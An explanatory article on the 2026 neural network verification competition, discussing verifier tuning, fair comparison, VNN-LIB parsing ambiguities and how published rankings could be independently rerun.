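The highest-placed verifier that needs no licence is n2v, in eighth place. It is a Python rewrite of NNV, a MATLAB tool, by the same group, intended to be easier to adopt. In the regular track, n2v found 1,045 counterexamples to NNV's 963, but proved only 632 properties to NNV's 1,028. So for now, avoiding MATLAB means fewer proofs, although the two programs also differ in other ways.

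### What the settings do

α,β-CROWN reads its settings from a file. Alberti, in *Support alpha-beta-CROWN configuration files*, added such a file for ACAS Xu to CAISAR, a platform that can run several verifiers on the same specification. Some of its settings are:

| Setting | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| enable_incomplete_verification | False | Skips the initial attempt to prove the property without branching |
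| bound_prop_method | crown | Selects the method for computing bounds |
| batch_size | 1000 | Sets how many cases the GPU handles at once |
| iteration | 10 | Sets how many rounds the program spends improving bounds |
| share_slopes | True | Reuses slopes between bounds, which makes them slightly looser |

These choices suit small networks. An ACAS Xu network has only 300 ReLU neurons, so a GPU can easily handle 1,000 cases at once. On an image classifier with millions of parameters, the same batch size might exceed the GPU's memory, and a file that works on the 24 GB card could fail on the 16 GB one. α,β-CROWN can also run in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic, which affects its speed and its answers on borderline instances.

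Developers can set these values by hand or let a program search for good ones. If θ is one choice of values for all the settings, and c(θ, i) is the cost of running the verifier with θ on instance i, the program looks for the θ that minimises the average cost on n training instances:

(1/n) × [c(θ, 1) + c(θ, 2) + … + c(θ, n)].

The tuning could minimise the penalised running time. The gain then has to be measured on instances not used for tuning, since settings that fit the training instances may not help on others.

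Testing every combination of settings is impractical. Ten settings with four values each give 1,048,576 combinations, and testing these one after another on 100 training instances, at 100 seconds per instance, would take about 330 years. Configuration programs therefore test a small number of promising combinations and usually drop the bad ones after a few instances.

In *Automated algorithm configuration of α,β-CROWN* (2026), Konstantin Kaulen and Holger Hoos applied this approach to the competition's winner. Kaulen cites that paper to explain why he entered SuperSimple, his minimal verifier. He argues that state-of-the-art verifiers are complex to configure, and he wanted to see how much a non-expert could verify without a highly specialised system.

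Earlier attempts at automatic configuration had mixed results. *Auto-Verify* (Spek, 2023) reports that König and colleagues cut the CPU time of verifiers based on mixed-integer programming by factors of 1.6 to 10.3. They built a portfolio of configured verifiers, so part of the gain may come from running several verifiers, not just from better settings.

Spek then tried automatic configuration on a more varied set of four verifiers, including nnenum and α,β-CROWN, and found no meaningful improvement within his computing budget. He attributes this to long running times, very different instances and error-prone verifiers. Running the verifiers in parallel with their default settings, however, made verification up to 1.5 times faster and reduced timeouts by a factor of up to 1.12.

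Settings may still matter despite Spek's result, because a search with a larger budget might have found better ones. Tuning may be why α,β-CROWN solved two certified-training instances in the contest that its standard configuration had apparently failed to solve. Spek also notes that verifiers often don't expose or document all their settings, so an outsider may not know what there is to tune.

### Tuned and untuned verifiers

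NeuralSAT's developers claim that it needs no tuning. The NNV team chooses its methods to suit each benchmark, while Agate's developer tuned only the batch size, reducing it for large networks.

If NeuralSAT needs no benchmark-specific settings, as its developers claim, its results are easier to repeat because there are no such settings to copy. But the claim doesn't cover how the developers chose the default settings. If they chose them by watching results on public benchmarks, the defaults are tuned to those benchmarks, even though they stay the same from one benchmark to the next.

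Comparing a tuned verifier with an untuned one can reverse the ranking. Suppose two verifiers, P and Q, solve these numbers of instances out of 100:

| Verifier | Default settings | Tuned settings |
|---|---|---|
| P | 60 | 80 |
| Q | 70 | 90 |

Q solves ten more instances than P when both use their default settings, and ten more when both are tuned. But if P's developers tune their own verifier and run Q with its default settings, they will report 80 instances solved for P and 70 for Q. This can happen without any intent to bias the comparison, because they know what each of P's settings does but have only the documentation for Q.

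In the regular track in 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 527 more instances than NeuralSAT. Some of this gap may come from better algorithms and some from tuning, and the published scores don't separate the two. Running α,β-CROWN on the same instances with one fixed configuration would give an estimate of how much comes from tuning, as would tuning NeuralSAT for each benchmark.

A fair comparison could give every verifier the same computing budget for tuning on the same training instances. Alternatively, it could run them all with default settings, as König and colleagues did. This rewards developers who choose good defaults but reveals less about how well each method can perform when experts tune it. Ladner and colleagues list less tuning among their ideas for future contests.

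### How two verifiers can read one file differently

A rerun can also go wrong if two programs interpret the same property file differently. VNN-LIB 1.0, the competition's property format since 2021, is a subset of SMT-LIB, a language for logic solvers. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues point out in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) that VNN-LIB 1.0 has no formal definition of its syntax or meaning. Each team had to write its own parser, the part of the program that reads the file, and Ladner and colleagues report subtle differences in what these parsers accepted.

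A small difference in how a parser reads a property can change the result. A two-neuron network can compute y = |x| for x between −1 and 1. If a property is violated only when y is greater than 1, it holds for this network, because y never exceeds 1. But if a parser treats "greater than" as "greater than or equal to", x = 1 becomes a counterexample and the property is violated. Agate's parser, for example, did not support strict inequalities when its developer submitted it.

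Misreading "or" as "and" would be more dangerous. An image classifier with three classes fails if either wrong class scores higher than the correct one. A parser that replaced this "or" with "and" would make the verifier look for an input where both wrong classes score higher. If only one of them ever can, the verifier would find no such input and wrongly declare the network robust. Ladner and colleagues do not say whether parser differences have changed any competition results.

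Errors in VNN-LIB files are hard to spot. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a robustness property for a network with 792 inputs and ten classes that takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB. The person writing the file must also negate the property correctly.

VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and strict rules about types, and comes with parsers for use in languages including C++, Python, Julia and OCaml. If teams adopt these parsers, they should at least agree on which files are valid. The new version can also express nonlinear constraints and properties that involve several networks.

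These additions could remove some workarounds. In LinearizeNN, the aircraft-taxiing benchmark, the permitted outputs depend on the inputs. To express this in the old format, the proposers added connections that copy the inputs to the output, plus an extra layer. The proposers of the power-grid benchmark built their constraint equations into the network, because VNN-LIB could not express trigonometric functions. In both cases, the verifier has to process a more complicated network than the one whose behaviour matters.

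During the transition to version 2.0, verifiers used the old version of a benchmark when they couldn't read something in the new one, so anyone repeating a run needs to know which file the verifier used. The organisers plan to move entirely to version 2.0 next year.

Under the new format, networks are still described in ONNX, which Cordeiro and colleagues note also lacks a formal definition. Its documentation describes convolution, one of the most common operations in image networks, in a single sentence without proper mathematics, and refers to other software for some details. A working group is developing a stricter version of ONNX for safety-related systems. VNN-LIB 2.0 could not have prevented the average-pooling bug that α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT shared, because that bug concerned the network, not the property.

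### Who has checked earlier results

Ladner and colleagues describe no independent rerun of an earlier competition. The studies by König, Zhou, Troxell and their colleagues had other aims, and none tested whether a published ranking can be reproduced. König and colleagues analysed the published 2022 results without repeating the runs. Zhou and colleagues, who include developers of α,β-CROWN, ran the 2024 competition versions of the verifiers on new networks. Troxell and colleagues used two older benchmarks but ran every verifier without a GPU. These studies did find errors and bugs that the competition had missed.

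Checks of individual answers go further. Manino and colleagues confirmed nearly all the violations they rechecked in C. The footnote about Marabou's unsound proofs in 2023 corrected a set of "holds" answers but left the ranking unchanged.

MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* is a worked example that shows MATLAB users how to run the competition's winning verifier on the ACAS Xu properties. It lets people outside the field repeat at least one benchmark with little preparation. However, it is a tutorial rather than an audit, and ACAS Xu is a weak test because the best verifiers now solve all of it.

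Wrappers such as DNNV reduce the work further. Spek's Auto-Verify installs its four verifiers, keeps their software environments separate and gives them a uniform interface. But a wrapper can introduce its own errors, as DNNV may have done in the comparison by König and colleagues. If a rerun through a wrapper fails, the next step should be to run the verifier directly with its developers' scripts.

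### What the public files and platform make possible

The organisers have published the 2026 benchmarks, a results file for each verifier and the scripts that calculate the scores. Anyone can use these to recompute the ranking with a different penalty or different weights, without running a verifier. Recomputing it can reveal mistakes in the scoring, but not in the runs.

The organisers released their evaluation platform in 2026. It installs a verifier and runs it on the benchmarks inside a Docker container, which packages a program with the software it needs so that it behaves similarly on different computers. The organisers mainly wanted to let teams test their entries on their own servers, because running every submission on Amazon's machines had become expensive. An outsider could also use the platform to repeat the competition's procedure. A slower GPU might still miss the time limit,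 though, so a close rerun needs the same type of machine.

Rerunning a single verifier takes a manageable amount of computing. The time limits in the regular track add up to 132.2 hours, so a full rerun of α,β-CROWN would take at most about five and a half days on one machine, not counting installation and start-up. Rerunning all 13 verifiers would take at most about 72 days of machine time, and probably much less, since many instances finish early and several verifiers skip some benchmarks.

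A smaller rerun could repeat the least certain results, ACT's 200 unconfirmed proofs on the vision transformers, in at most 5.6 hours. It would show whether the listed version returns "holds" on all of them. Checking whether those answers are correct would require a different verifier or a stronger attack.

Repeated runs would also show how much results vary by chance. Ladner and colleagues give one result per verifier and benchmark, with no estimate of this variation. The traffic signs benchmark would be a good place to start, because it accounts for more than half of α,β-CROWN's lead over Vibecheck. Running both verifiers on it five times would take at most 60 hours.
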